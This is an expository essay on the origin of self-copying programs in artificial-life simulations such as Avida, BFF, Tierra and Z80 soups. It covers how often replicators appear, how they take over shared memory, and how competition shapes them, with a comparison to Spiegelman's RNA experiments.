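Christoph Adami and Thomas LaBar tested one billion random Avida genomes, each 15 instructions long and drawn from a language of 26, and found 58 replicators. If every instruction had to match the hand-written replicator of that length that comes with Avida, a random genome would succeed only about once in 10²¹ attempts. *From Entropy to Information*, the paper that reports the test, calculates that 1,000 processors testing a million genomes per second each would need about 50,000 years to find a match.

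They explain this by distinguishing a program's length from the information it needs. If D is the number of different instructions and I is the number of instructions' worth of information that replication requires, the chance that a random program replicates is

P = D^(−I)

For 58 replicators in a billion, I is about 5.1, so only about five of the fifteen instructions' worth of content matters, and the rest can vary. The same search found 106 replicators per billion at length 30 and about 57 per billion at length 100, so longer genomes were not much less likely to replicate. By the same formula, one replicator in 29 million uniformly random BFF programs gives an I of only about 3.1 bytes, although the programs are 64 bytes long.

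The counts also depend on what we accept as a copy. LaBar and colleagues reanalyzed the same billion genomes with a setting that kept offspring length fixed and found 75 replicators. Only 22 of these copied themselves exactly when mutation was off, though the offspring of the other 53 could also reproduce.

#### The exhaustive search in Avida

Researchers can test every possible program of a very short length, so they can count the replicators instead of estimating their number. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* reports that a test of every seven-instruction Avida genome found no replicators, and an earlier search had found none of length five or six. Of the about 209 billion genomes of length eight, exactly 914 replicate, or one in 228 million.

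All 914 self-copying genomes contain Avida's three instructions for allocating memory, copying and dividing, but these instructions are not enough. About 1.4% of possible eight-instruction genomes, or roughly 3 billion, contain all three, and only about one in 3 million of those can copy itself. The rest lack a loop, have their instructions in the wrong order, or fail in some other way.

The 914 replicators are also unevenly spread. Almost three quarters belong to four large clusters, in which a single mutation can turn one replicator into another, while 20 have no neighbors. A random search therefore spends nearly all its time in regions with no replicators, but mutations near an existing replicator are much more likely to find another.

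#### The mix of building blocks

In Avida, as in BFF, a better mix of instructions greatly improves the odds that a random program copies itself. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurs in the 58 random replicators, then generated another billion genomes with those frequencies. This time they found 14,495 replicators, a 250-fold increase. Their formula had predicted only about an 81-fold increase, probably because it ignores which instructions tend to occur together and where in the genome they tend to occur.

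The improvement depends on how common each instruction is in the mix. If the mix left out the instruction that splits off the offspring, the search would never find a replicator. Frequencies taken from replicators of a different length also worked less well. A search among eight-instruction genomes found about 16 replicators per 100 million when the mix came from 15-instruction replicators, compared with 230 when it came from eight-instruction replicators.

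*Information-theoretic considerations concerning the origin of life* (2014) argues that life could begin quite easily wherever chemistry supplies building blocks in roughly the proportions a replicator needs. This conditional claim is sound, but in the Avida experiment the researchers took the favorable mix from replicators they had already found. BFF is more informative about whether such a mix can arise unaided, because its interactions shift the mix without relying on known replicators.

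#### Languages where no replicator appeared

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different place if the result is zero or less. In principle this is enough to compute anything, and self-copying programs are possible, but the shortest one the team managed to write takes 60 bytes. They then designed a variant whose shortest known replicator takes 25 bytes. Random soups in both languages remained almost completely random even after billions of executions.

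Unlike the grid world of Cotler and colleagues, these languages allow replicators, but none appeared by itself. When the team put a single hand-written replicator into a soup, its copies often took over quickly, so the difficulty lies entirely in getting the first one.

Forth, a language that keeps its working values on a stack, is at the opposite extreme and supports the idea that a replicator's length matters. In the team's version, one particular byte copies itself into the partner program when it runs on an empty stack. Almost all of the Forth soups went through a takeover within 1,000 epochs, and programs that copy whole strings developed from this one-byte replicator.

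Length is probably not the only factor, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge. If all 25 bytes of the SUBLEQ variant's replicator had to be exact, a random string would have about a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of containing it, but the Avida results suggest that many of those bytes may be able to vary. Another difference is that interactions between random BFF programs change the mix of bytes long before a replicator exists, while interactions between random SUBLEQ programs leave it almost uniform. A SUBLEQ replicator therefore has to arise by uniform random sampling, the slowest method in Knierim and colleagues' comparison.

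### Earlier simulations that started without a replicator

Three earlier projects had looked for self-copying in unseeded worlds. The simplest replicator, the identity function discussed earlier, came from Walter Fontana and Leo Buss's AlChemy. The simulator picks two functions at random, applies the first to the second, simplifies the result, adds it to the population, and then deletes a random function. Mathis, Patel and colleagues explain in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry* (2024) that the identity function is so short that most random starting populations are likely to contain it. Simple copying functions typically spread quickly until the number of different functions falls toward one.

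Fontana and Buss then banned any reaction that produced a copy of one of its inputs. The populations settled into groups of functions that produced one another, so the group reproduced even though no member copied itself. These groups survived repeated additions of random functions. Mathis and colleagues reran the original code on modern computers and found that complex groups appear more often than Fontana and Buss had thought. The groups appeared even in some runs without the ban, so a replicator as easy to find as the identity function doesn't always take over.

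Coreworld's programs were more realistic but less successful at copying themselves. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) used the ten instructions of the game Core War in a circular memory, where the copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the one it was copying. This noise eventually broke every human-written program, including those designed to win at Core War, and they died out. Runs that started from random code mostly produced simple loops.

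When Rasmussen and colleagues started Coreworld with an eight-instruction replicator, it soon broke down, but its remains included copying loops that multiplied other instructions. In some runs, stable structures of 20 to 100 instructions then formed, made up mainly of an instruction that splits one point of execution into two. These structures seem to have lasted because the processor was always executing them in many places at once, so persistence in a noisy world does not necessarily require accurate self-copying. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators of only two instructions, one that copies and one that splits execution, also often took over in Coreworld.

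Computing power probably limited what these early projects could find. A typical Coreworld run executed about 22 million instructions in twelve hours. In one of the 2024 Forth experiments, where all code shared a single long memory, capable replicators generally emerged after about 180 billion instructions, which took roughly a minute. That is about 8,000 times as many instructions, though the worlds are too different for a direct comparison.

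Pargellis's Amoeba, from the 1990s, was the closest predecessor of BFF. It resembles Tierra but starts with random instructions. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis emphasize that Amoeba has no write protection, which gave its programs more open access to memory than Tierra's had. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute Amoeba's replicators either to lucky initial code or to mutations of imperfect replicators that came from such code. They contrast this with BFF, where they see replicators arising through self-modification.

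A result from Amoeba complicates estimates of how rare replicators are. Pargellis chose its 32 instructions so that a random sequence should need nine essential ones to copy itself. But *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. Each member could use its neighbors' points of execution, so it didn't need the code for keeping its own. If each essential instruction has to be one particular instruction out of 32, needing two fewer makes a random sequence about 1,000 times as likely to contain them all.

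The Avida searches and the BFF detector test each program alone or against noise. They would miss programs that can reproduce only with the help of similar neighbors, so their counts may be too low if replicators are defined to include such programs.

### Are these languages built for copying?

A strong objection to these experiments is that they find self-copying programs because their designers put copying into the language. BFF and Avida both have ready-made copying instructions. Adami and LaBar note that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". The one-byte replicator in Forth comes close to this.

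The arrangement of memory also affects whether replicators emerge. BFF joins two programs of equal length, so each program has a space of exactly the right size next to it to copy itself into. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues moved the instruction set of their Forth soup into a single long memory, no replicators emerged, although a hand-written one filled the whole memory. They had to find a different instruction set for the long memory. Similarly, BFF in a long memory produced looping replicators only when the two heads started some distance apart, apparently more than 8 bytes. The published successes are thus partly the result of researchers adjusting their setups until replicators emerged.

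Copying instructions, however, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to copy itself. SUBLEQ has none, but the hand-written replicators copy themselves by subtraction. And an instruction that copies one byte is not enough to make a program copy all of itself. Billions of Avida genomes have the right three instructions and still fail to replicate.

The best reply to the objection is that replicators also emerge with the instruction sets of real processors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found them in a grid of random 16-byte programs run on an emulator of the Zilog Z80, a commercial chip whose instruction set wasn't designed for artificial life. The first replicators used the instruction that pushes a value onto the stack, a region of memory for temporary storage. The emulator started the stack at the end of the joined memory, so each push wrote part of the program into its neighbor.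 In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues removed the Z80 instructions that later replicators used to copy memory, and a different method of copying emerged. Runs with the instruction set of the Intel 8080, another real chip, produced replicators made of two repeated bytes.

The Z80 results suggest that self-copying doesn't need a specially designed language, since almost every useful instruction set can move data, but it may still need a permissive environment. The Z80 emulator wrapped invalid addresses around to valid ones so that random programs couldn't reach outside their memory, automatically gave every pair processor time, and let each program overwrite its neighbor. Ordinary operating systems generally prevent programs from overwriting each other, whatever instructions the chip provides.

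## How a single self-copying program takes over shared memory

The first replicator in a soup is one program among many thousands, and it often disappears before it spreads. A replicator appears when some process happens to put the right bytes in the right order, but whether it then takes over depends on what happens when it meets other programs. Knierim and colleagues found that random mutation produced replicators among isolated programs, where none could spread. In SUBLEQ soups, hand-written replicators often took over, although none had appeared by itself.

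### The same pair in two orders

In BFF, a replicator spreads by overwriting its partners. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this as a chemical reaction, S + F → 2S, where S is the replicator and F (for "food") is any other program.

The order of the two programs matters a great deal. The replicator that the team used for seeding has the loop `[{.>]` inside a second loop. If the simulator puts this replicator first, the inner loop copies it backward into the partner, one byte per pass. A zero byte ends the inner loop, but the outer loop then lowers the zero by one, which turns it into 255, and copying resumes. After 64 passes, the copy has replaced all of the partner's bytes. The partner's code never runs, so its original contents don't affect the result.

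If the simulator puts the replicator second, the partner's code runs first. A random partner contains only two or three instructions, which rarely do much harm. The processor then continues into the replicator's code with both heads still at or near the start of the partner. The loop copies whatever is under the first head, so it copies the partner's bytes over the replicator. After nearly 60 passes, it overwrites its own closing bracket and stops. The partner survives almost unchanged, and only a few bytes of the replicator are left.

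Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say only that the code on the left may irreversibly destroy a replicator on the right. The rules of the language imply that the replicator's own loop usually destroys it. The replicator stays intact if the run ends before the processor reaches it, which happens mainly when the code on the left contains a closing bracket with no opening bracket before it.

### The odds for a single replicator

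In a simple model, each replicator meets one non-replicator per epoch and is equally likely to be first or second. If it is first, there are two replicators afterwards. If it is second, the encounter destroys it with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The average number of replicators then grows by (1 − q)/2 per epoch, because half of the encounters add one and the other half remove q on average. To find the chance E that the whole lineage dies out, we can use the same reasoning as for the branching process described earlier:

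E = ½E² + ½(q + (1 − q)E)

The solutions are E = 1 and E = q. The smaller one is the answer, so the replicator's chance of founding a takeover is 1 − q. The table applies this to a soup of 131,072 programs.

| q | Chance of founding a takeover | Growth per epoch | Typical time for a surviving lineage to reach half the soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | about 30 epochs |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | about 50 epochs |
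| 0.78 | 22% | 11% | about 100 epochs |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | about 190 epochs |

Even a replicator that nothing can destroy grows by only half per epoch, because it makes no copy when it is second.

We can estimate q from the rules of BFF. About 22% of random 64-byte programs contain at least one closing bracket (1 − (255/256)⁶⁴). The replicator usually survives behind one of these programs but rarely behind the other 78%, so q is about 0.78 and the chance of founding a takeover is about 22%. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one copy of this replicator into a random soup, 22% of the soups had a takeover within 128 epochs.

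The match is closer than we should expect from such a simple model. The model leaves out mutation, but this matters little at the default rate, because only about 1.5% of programs acquire a mutated byte in each epoch and only about a quarter of this replicator's bytes matter for copying. The model also ignores damage from the partner's own instructions and assumes that partners stay random. The mix of bytes actually shifts over thousands of epochs, so a replicator that appears late in a run is paired with programs that contain more instructions than the seeded one's partners did. Measuring q directly would give better evidence than this estimate.

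The seeded runs tested only one replicator design, and it copes with zeros better than some of the replicators that emerge by themselves. So it is a stretch for Agüera y Arcas and colleagues to infer from these runs that roughly a fifth of all replicators take over. Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, who worked with them on the experiments, said in an interview that other replicators had probably appeared and died out in the run they traced byte by byte, but that they had no way to detect those replicators at the time.

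Early extinction also explains little of the gap noted earlier between the two BFF papers. If a new replicator appeared every 38 epochs and one in five took over, a takeover should begin after about 190 epochs. But most of the original runs had no takeover within 16,000 epochs. Either replicators appear much less often in the original version of BFF, or most of them spread much less well than the hand-written one.

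### How long a takeover takes

When any two programs can interact, nearly every program a replicator meets is a non-replicator until replicators are common. The number of replicators therefore grows by a constant factor per epoch, and they fill half of a soup of n programs in time proportional to log n.

Takeovers are slower on a grid. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged 32,400 BFF programs in a 240 × 135 grid and let each one interact only with programs at most two cells away in each direction. A replicator inside a patch of replicators has only other replicators to overwrite, so the patch grows only at its edge. The edge advances at a roughly constant speed, so the time to cover the grid is proportional to its side length, or to √n for a square grid of n programs. On this grid the edge can't advance more than two cells per epoch, so a replicator in the center needs at least 60 epochs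 to reach the far ends.

The difference increases with the size of the soup. If all programs can meet, having 100 times as many programs adds only about seven doublings to a takeover, but on a grid it makes the takeover take ten times as long. The number of replicators on a grid grows roughly with the square of time, which is the same parabolic law that crowding produces in the molecular simulations discussed earlier.

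A few long-distance pairings probably make a big difference to how replicators spread. Cicala and colleagues used 32 grids of 128 × 128 programs, in which 95% of pairings were between neighbors and the other 5% could involve a program from any grid. Each long-distance pairing can start a new patch far from the existing ones, so replicators can reach distant programs before the edge of an existing patch does. Without these pairings, a replicator could never leave the grid where it first appeared.

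A takeover also increases the amount of processor time that programs use. In Antikythera's *Origins*, a book chapter about the BFF experiments, Agüera y Arcas writes that an average interaction in a random soup performs only a couple of operations, but that the number rises into the thousands once programs copy themselves in full. The simulator allows every pair the same maximum, so the replicators use time that random programs leave idle rather than taking it from other programs. In this respect BFF differs from a world where programs compete for limited processor time.

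### Local and temporary success

Some replicators spread for a while and then stop. The clearest examples come from the Forth experiments in a single memory of 65,536 bytes, where the simulator repeatedly starts running code at a random position. Replicators that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "bad" appeared within seconds. Most were loop-free sequences of instructions that put a value on the stack and copy it. They filled their surroundings with similar code, but mutations broke them before they could spread further.

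The "good" replicators that later took over the whole memory had loops, and most also had a long stretch of inactive code before the part that copied. Starting in the middle of a replicator usually causes an error, and this padding makes a random start more likely to come before the working part, although it also reduces the number of copies that fit into memory.

The two-byte replicators that emerged with the Intel 8080's instruction set spread very well without a loop. Execution that starts on the first byte copies the pair. If it starts on the second, it writes zeros, which do no harm because the 8080 skips over them. This may be why no looping replicator ever replaced the two-byte ones.

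A replicator can take over much of a soup and then go extinct. This happened in the BFF run that the team traced byte by byte. The first successful replicators used a loop that ended if the byte they were about to overwrite was zero. As they spread, they left zeros at the ends of programs throughout the soup, until they could no longer copy themselves. Activity fell almost to its level before the takeover. Later, a different family took over. Its loop tested the byte it was copying from instead, so zeros in the partner didn't stop it.

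In this case, the replicators died out because they had put their partners' memory into a state that their own method of copying couldn't handle, even though the memory was still there and any program could still write to it. Such collapses seem to be uncommon, since Randazzo and Versari said that most runs show a single sharp rise with no extinction.

### Blocking takeover without blocking replicators

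The best evidence that a replicator's appearance and its takeover have separate causes comes from experiments that restrict how programs combine copied pieces. PodRocket's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* describes a talk in which Agüera y Arcas presented an earlier version of this result. He argued that mergers of existing pieces of code are the main source of novelty in evolution, and according to the description, the experiments proved that blocking deep ancestry trees "prevents the transition entirely". We would expect this if replicators had to be assembled in many layers, with small working pieces merging into larger ones.

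Knierim and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas himself, reexamined the claim in 2026 with their test for individual replicators. They define a merger as the copying of at least two neighboring bytes that no earlier step had copied together. A merger's depth is the number of layers of earlier mergers it builds on, and its width is the number of different parent strings that went into it. The simulator cancels any interaction that would produce a merger above a chosen limit and returns both programs to the soup unchanged.

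Replicators still appeared under these limits, and the first one took only somewhat longer to appear even when the maximum depth or width was as low as 2. The strictest limits ruled out all copying, so programs could change each other only by raising or lowering single bytes by one. Under these strictest limits, about 40% of runs still produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

The limits therefore prevented replicators from taking over. In the earlier experiments, this was mistaken for a failure of replicators to emerge, which is understandable because compressing the whole soup reveals a replicator only after it has spread.

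A ban on all copying prevents a takeover because a replicator can't make even one copy. It is less clear why the looser limits also prevent one. One plausible explanation is that mutations gradually use up the permitted depth. Recopying a string exactly doesn't count as a merger, but copying a mutated byte along with its neighbors does, and the result is one layer deeper. After a few mutations, the simulator would cancel every further attempt by that lineage to copy itself. If this is right, the experiments provide little evidence about whether takeovers need complex combinations of code. They would mainly confirm that a replicator can appear through one lucky arrangement but needs thousands of successful copies in a row to take over.

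### The winner is a changing family

Takeover rarely leaves a soup full of identical programs. Many replicators in the BFF runs that Randazzo and Versari described had the same working code and differed only in bytes that do nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found several slightly different replicators on a grid of Forth programs after 20,000 steps and concluded that no individual program ever dominates the soup.

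The model helps explain this. Once replicators fill the soup, a new variant almost always meets another replicator, and whichever of the two comes first overwrites the other. So q is now close to 1 instead of 0.78, and a variant that copies as well as the rest gains nothing on average. In a well-mixed soup of 131,072 programs, its chance of taking over by luck is only about 1 in 131,072. Equally good variants therefore coexist for a long time while their numbers drift up and down. On a grid they can last even longer, because they settle in different regions and meet only along the borders.

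A variant needs some advantage to replace the established family, and robustness to mutation is often enough. Cicala and colleagues observed this in their soups of 32-byte Z80 programs. The first replicators to take over were long chains of instruction pairs, and each pair copied two bytes into the partner program. The chain filled the program, so nearly any mutation damaged it. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, and needed only a few bytes to set it up. Most mutations therefore hit bytes that were not involved in copying.

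On average over 100 runs, the LDIR replicators replaced the chains. Rewarding programs for solving mathematical tasks sped up the replacement, but it also happened without the tasks. When Cicala and colleagues deliberately mutated one, four or eight bytes, the LDIR replicators kept copying without errors significantly more often than the chains did. This is similar to survival of the flattest, except that there is no sign that the more robust replicators had to copy more slowly.

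More takeovers usually follow the first. Agüera y Arcas describes replicators spreading in successive waves across a 200 × 200 grid of Z80 programs. In a BFF run charted by Antikythera, the number of instructions per program kept rising after replicators had filled the soup.

### What a takeover requires

Each of these takeovers happened in a soup or memory of fixed size, so none depended on unlimited growth. They depended on a strong form of open access, in which a program can write to memory that another program already occupies. Without this access, a replicator would have to find empty space, and a BFF soup has none. Memory protection prevents this overwriting, but a world can make room for replicators in other ways, such as through an operating system that deletes old programs to make space for new ones.

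To take over, a replicator also needs repeated contact with programs that aren't yet copies of itself, because running next to a single partner can at most double it. The pattern of contact affects how far a replicator spreads as well as how fast, since separated groups can stay free of it indefinitely.

Finally, replicators must make copies faster than they lose them. In the model, the hand-written BFF replicator grows by 11% per epoch before mutation. If mutations broke more than about 10% of the copies in each epoch, the lineage would shrink however many partners it met. About 16 of the replicator's bytes matter for copying, so the mutation rate would have to reach roughly 0.65% per byte, or 27 times the default, to break that many copies. In Coreworld, by contrast, copying errors soon broke the hand-written replicator.

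## What competition among self-copying programs keeps and discards

Once every program in a world copies itself, the ability to copy no longer gives any of them an advantage. They still differ in how fast they copy, how often copying fails and what they need from their surroundings, and selection acts on these differences. Tierra reaches this stage quickly because it starts with a working replicator. After the simulator executes about 400,000 instructions, roughly 375 copies of the hand-written ancestor, together with the blocks they have reserved for offspring, fill 80% of memory. From then on, a new program gets room only when an old one dies.

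### Death and processor time in Tierra

A routine that Ray called the "reaper" decides which programs die. Without it, he told the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, "the creatures would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. Each newborn program joins the bottom of a queue. When memory gets too full, the reaper removes the program at the top by taking away its processor and its claim to its memory. A program that makes an error, such as jumping to a marker that doesn't exist, usually moves up one place. A program that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions usually moves down. Most programs die of old age, but faulty ones tend to die sooner.

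Because of Tierra's write protection, one program can displace another only through the reaper. When memory is full, births and deaths roughly balance, so the average program leaves about one copy and a lineage can grow only if others shrink.

Ray could give every program an equal slice of processor time or make the slice depend on the program's length. Equal slices favor short programs because they need fewer instructions to copy themselves.

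The way programs refer to places in memory also mattered. Tierra's language uses pattern matching rather than numerical addresses. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 do nothing when executed and serve only as markers, in patterns of zeros and ones. A jump instruction comes with a pattern, and the simulator continues execution at the nearest complementary pattern. The search usually extends 200 to 400 instructions, well beyond the program's own boundary, and a program is allowed to execute any code the search finds.

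### Parasites and their successors

The ancestor's copying loop is in a separate stretch of code, the copy procedure, which begins with the marker 1100. The marker 1110 is at the end of the whole program. If a mutation flips the third bit of 1100, that marker also becomes 1110, and the program treats the start of its copy procedure as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions.

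The resulting offspring has no copy procedure and can't reproduce alone. But when it calls the missing procedure, the search often finds one in a neighboring program, and the offspring becomes a parasite that runs the neighbor's code on its own processor. The copy loop executes ten instructions for each one it copies, so copying 35 fewer saves about 350 of the 813 instructions the ancestor executes to reproduce. With equal slices of processor time, the parasite should reproduce about 1.75 times as fast as the ancestor. Such parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

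Despite their speed, the parasites don't take over completely. They compete with their hosts for room, though running a host's code does it no direct harm. As hosts become scarce, more parasites fail to find a copy procedure within range. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover as the parasites die. When Ray turned mutation off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. A parasite's fitness depends on how common its hosts are, so the constant fitness values in the earlier examples don't apply.

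Ray describes several further steps:

- **Resistant hosts.** Some programs of 79 instructions resist the parasite. When he put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. He doesn't explain how the resistance works.
- **A new parasite.** A 51-instruction descendant of the first parasite, with seven instructions in place of one, coexisted with a resistant host in a stable cycle. Fourteen other parasites of the same length failed to invade.
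- **Hyperparasites.** These are 80-instruction programs that exploit parasites, though they can also reproduce without them. When a parasite's processor executes a normal copy procedure, it returns to the parasite's code afterwards. A hyperparasite's procedure jumps to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead and measures the hyperparasite again. The parasite's processor then holds the location and length of the hyperparasite, and from then on it makes copies of that.
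- **Cooperators.** Hyperparasites drive the parasites extinct, which leaves a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then spread. To measure itself again, a cooperator jumps to a marker at the end of a similar program just before it in memory, and execution runs on from there into its own beginning. It can't reproduce without such a neighbor.
- **Cheats.** A 27-instruction program that lies between two cooperators intercepts this jump. It loads its own location and length into the cooperator's processor, which then copies the cheat.

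Ray thinks cooperation spread because it allows programs to be shorter. The cooperators' markers are three instructions long instead of four, and they need fewer distinct markers because they catch each other's jumps. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray doesn't report how many runs went through all of its steps, so it is evidence that competition can produce this sequence, but not that it usually does.

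Parasites can also slow the loss of diversity. Ray started a community with host programs of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's own. He appears to have made this comparison only once, but the result fits the cycles. A parasite does worse when its hosts are scarce, so it can hold back a host that would otherwise crowd out the rest.

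Each of these programs spread because its instructions led processors to make more copies of it, given the other programs present. Which programs replicate well therefore changes as the population changes, even if the simulator's rules stay the same.

### Core War and the effect of write protection

Tierra's programs exploit each other's code partly because they can't destroy it. In Core War, by contrast, either program may write anywhere in the shared memory, and a program loses when it reaches something it can't execute. Players therefore write programs that try to destroy each other. Dwarf, an example from the original *Scientific American* column, never copies itself. It writes a zero into every fifth address, and an opponent that tries to execute one of these zeros loses. Imp, another example, is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself to the next address, overwriting whatever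 is in its way.

Core War is a contest among programs, but it has no natural selection in the sense used here, because programs don't mutate during a game and the players decide which designs to keep and improve. Ray also doubted that such programs could evolve. The language has about ten types of instruction, but most include numbers that specify where to act, so there are about 10¹¹ distinct instructions. A random change is therefore very unlikely to produce anything that works. The breakdown of the human-written programs in Coreworld supports his view.

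The effects of open memory access depend on what programs may do with it. Where programs can read and execute each other's code but not overwrite it, as in Tierra, they benefit from using a neighbor's copying code. Where they can overwrite each other, they can benefit from destroying a neighbor even without copying anything. In BFF, a program copies itself by overwriting its neighbor, so copying also destroys the neighbor.

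### Why programs lose code they don't need

Code that doesn't help with copying still takes time to copy. Ten unneeded instructions made Tierra's ancestor execute about 100 extra instructions each time it copied itself, or 12% of the total. If all programs get equal slices of processor time, a mutant without those ten instructions reproduces faster, and its descendants should gradually replace the longer program.

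In Ray's runs with selection for short programs, length fell from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30, depending on the run. The shortest replicator executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, compared with 839 for the original program. Each run eventually stopped improving, and one that stopped at 30 instructions didn't reach 22 even with much more time. Competition therefore found good replicators, but not always the best one possible.

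#### Spiegelman's RNA

A similar loss happens in chemistry. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies the RNA. After 20 minutes, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and repeated this for 74 transfers. They gradually shortened the time between transfers to five minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first would dominate each sample.

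In nature, this RNA has to carry the instructions for building new viruses. In the tube it only had to multiply, and it stopped being infectious after the fourth transfer. By the end it had lost 83% of its length, and new copies appeared 15 times as fast. Most of this gain came from being shorter. A molecule 17% as long should take about a sixth of the time to copy, and the enzyme also added building blocks 2.6 times as fast, which together make copying roughly 15 times as fast.

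According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. A molecule without that sequence would have left no copies, however short it was.

*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the enzyme copies the RNA, so the RNA doesn't really copy itself. Like Tierra's 45-instruction parasite, the RNA lost the instructions for copying machinery that its surroundings supplied. But Mills and colleagues added the same enzyme at every transfer, whereas Tierra's parasites run short of copying code when they displace their hosts. The fresh ingredients also let the RNA keep multiplying between dilutions, so the experiment is closer to unlimited growth than any run of Tierra. The loss of unneeded code evidently doesn't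 require a full memory.

Selection kept whatever helped RNA copy under the conditions in each test tube, and that was not always a shorter length. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) repeated the transfers with so little of one building block that an earlier fast variant grew at only a quarter of its normal rate. After ten transfers, a different variant emerged. In another experiment, which *Constructive Approaches* also describes, the tubes contained a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three small mutations and resisted the chemical better.

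#### Paying for length

Tierra's programs didn't always shrink either. The outcome depended on how Ray set the slices of processor time:

| Slices of processor time | Program length over long runs |
| --- | --- |
| Favor short programs | fell to 22–30 instructions |
| Proportional to length | stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to 400–800 |
| Favor long programs | usually rose to the upper hundreds, but passed 23,000 in one run |

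When programs receive slices of processor time proportional to their length, each additional instruction brings the time needed to copy it, so added length doesn't slow replication. But longer programs accumulate more errors per copy. Ray reports that two communities died out after their dominant program lengths rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same. He suspects that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately, as we would expect near an error threshold.

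In one run, the simulator allocated processor time according to how much memory a program held, not how much code it contained. A 36-instruction program evolved that reserved a block of 72 and so received twice as much processor time. It had also become more efficient. Its loop copied three instructions on each pass, and it executed six instructions for each one copied, compared with the ancestor's ten. Ray calculates that the extra time was worth as much as cutting the six instructions to three. Under this rule, selection favored claiming more memory as well as copying more efficiently, because both let a program reproduce faster.

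#### Code that costs nothing

Code that doesn't help a program reproduce tends to disappear, even if copying it takes no extra time or resources. Suppose ten instructions perform a useful calculation that has no effect on reproduction, and any error in them ruins it. At an error rate of 0.1% per instruction, about 1% of copies lose the calculation. Selection doesn't remove these copies, because they reproduce as well as the others. After 69 generations, only about half of the lineages would still have the calculation. A useful ability can therefore survive for a while if copying it takes few resources, but it won't last unless it helps the program reproduce.

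Ray called his programs "wild" algorithms and said they did no useful work. He proposed inserting useful code into them and rewarding its results with processor time. Whether such code survives depends on whether the extra processor time makes up for how much the code slows copying.

### When solving tasks earns more chances to copy

Cicala and colleagues tested a related arrangement in their soups of 32-byte Z80 programs. They assigned each of the 32 grids, which they call niches, a different polynomial to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³. Eighteen were linear, ten quadratic and four cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder tasks require loops.

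Before two programs interact, the simulator tests the one that will run first. It puts a number from 0 to 15 into a processor register, runs the program alone for at most 512 instructions, and reads the answer from another register. If the program is right for three different numbers, the interaction almost always goes ahead; otherwise it goes ahead only 30% of the time. A program that answers correctly still has to overwrite its partner to reproduce. By contrast, Avida rewards solved tasks with processor time, which speeds up its built-in copying.

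As in the other soups, room is limited and programs can overwrite each other. The test only affects how often they get the opportunity.

#### Why the first replicators reduced task-solving

The number of tasks solved fell as the first replicators spread. These replicators were the long chains of load and push instructions described earlier. Each chain fills all 32 bytes, leaving no room for calculations. The chains also overwrote programs that could solve a task but couldn't copy themselves.

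A simple model explains why the reward didn't prevent this. When two types of program meet, each is equally likely to run first. The chance that the first to run copies itself is the chance that the interaction goes ahead multiplied by the chance that the program then makes a working copy. If failed copying leaves both programs unchanged, the type with the higher product gains on average. The table leaves out the small deduction for running time.

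| Type of program | Interaction goes ahead | Copying works | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the task but can't copy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies reliably but can't solve the task | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Solves the task and copies half the time | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves the task and copies reliably | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even a perfect solver loses to a simple replicator if it makes no copies. When solving is rewarded, a solver that copies itself poorly still gains as long as more than 30% of its copying attempts work. Without the reward, every interaction goes ahead, and a solver loses if its calculations interfere with copying at all.

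Usefulness survives competition only where it helps copying or barely hinders it. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, it helps because they made interactions depend on it. The programs' answers have no other effect on their reproduction.

#### How task-solving recovered

Task-solving recovered when replicators that used LDIR, the Z80's block-copy instruction, replaced the chains. In the version that Cicala and colleagues used to measure robustness, the copying code takes four bytes, which leaves 28 for other purposes. In all their runs, these compact replicators spread before the number of solved tasks grew. The same program could now copy itself and solve its task, and solving the task gave it more chances to copy.

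LDIR replicators still replaced the chains when Cicala and colleagues removed the test, though more slowly. The free space that later made calculations possible was therefore at first a by-product of more robust copying.

It is less clear how much of the faster replacement in the runs with tasks came from the reward. Removing the test also allowed the 70% of interactions that it would have blocked for a program with a wrong answer. Programs without tasks therefore had more chances to copy in each epoch, which should have sped up the replacement. But mutations occurred at the same rate per epoch, so there were fewer per interaction, which should have reduced the advantage of tolerating them. A better control would have kept the test but chosen at random which programs passed.

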